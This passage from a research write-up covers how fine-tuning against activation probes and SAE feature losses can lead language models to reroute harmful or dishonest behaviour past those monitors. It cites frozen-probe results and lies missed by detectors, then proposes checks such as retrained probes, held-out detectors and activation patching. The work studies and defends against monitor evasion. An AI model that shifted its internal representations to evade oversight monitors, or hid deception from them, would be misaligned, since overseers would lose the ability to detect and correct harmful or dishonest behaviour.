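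With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though no task loss rewarded harmful answers. This is probably because moving the activations across a fixed boundary takes a smaller change than writing different answers. The same failure is a risk for SASFT, CRISP and BLOCK-EM, which all use a frozen encoder, though their results show that it doesn't always happen. Preventing a new behaviour, as BLOCK-EM does, is also easier than removing an existing one, as these probes were meant to do.

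The researchers' remedy was to keep training the probes on the model's new activations after every update, using the same labelled examples. Harmfulness then fell substantially. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, the score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, with no loss of general ability.

Probes trained from scratch on the finished models also detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes trained on the original models. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. This is good evidence that such training doesn't have to destroy a monitor. However, the developer needs labelled examples to train new probes, and these would be harder to get for a form of deception that nobody has noticed.

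The harmlessness results were also messier than the scores alone would indicate. The models refused outright in at most 1 per cent of answers. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. The loss only specified what the activations should not look like, so it did not train the models to write good refusals, a problem the honesty experiment did not have.

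### How to check for rerouting

The feature loss can't detect rerouting, because it measures only the features that training has already pushed down. The most basic check is to test the model's behaviour throughout training, and to keep training and testing past the planned end of the run. In the toy example, a test at step 50 would have given no sign that the behaviour would return.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some detectors out of training as another check. If a held-out detector still finds the behaviour when the target features are barely active, the model is probably producing it through other features. The detector's threshold may also need lowering. Many undetected lies from their GRPO models scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. A held-out detector can still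 fail if it relies on much the same directions as the target features.

A retrained probe shows whether a developer could build a working monitor for the finished model, but not whether the behaviour has gone. A model may represent harmfulness clearly because it uses that representation to detect and avoid harm. Wehner and Fritz found that retraining recovered most of the accuracy that a large collection of held-out probes would have preserved, with far fewer resources.

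The closest equivalent for a feature loss is to repeat feature discovery on the fine-tuned model, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. If the search finds new features that control the behaviour, the developer can add them to the target set and train again from the original model. Adjusting the target features after every update, as in the probe experiment, isn't practical with this search because its second stage alone requires 44,000 answers. The developer could instead run the search at a few checkpoints, or use a comparison of activations that needs less compute to decide when a full search is worthwhile.

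A repeated feature search will also miss the change if the model has rerouted through directions that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Patching whole activation vectors avoids this limitation because it doesn't depend on the SAE. If the behaviour disappears when the original model's vectors replace the new ones at the penalised layer, but the repeated search finds nothing, the next step is to try another SAE or a probe trained on the raw activations.
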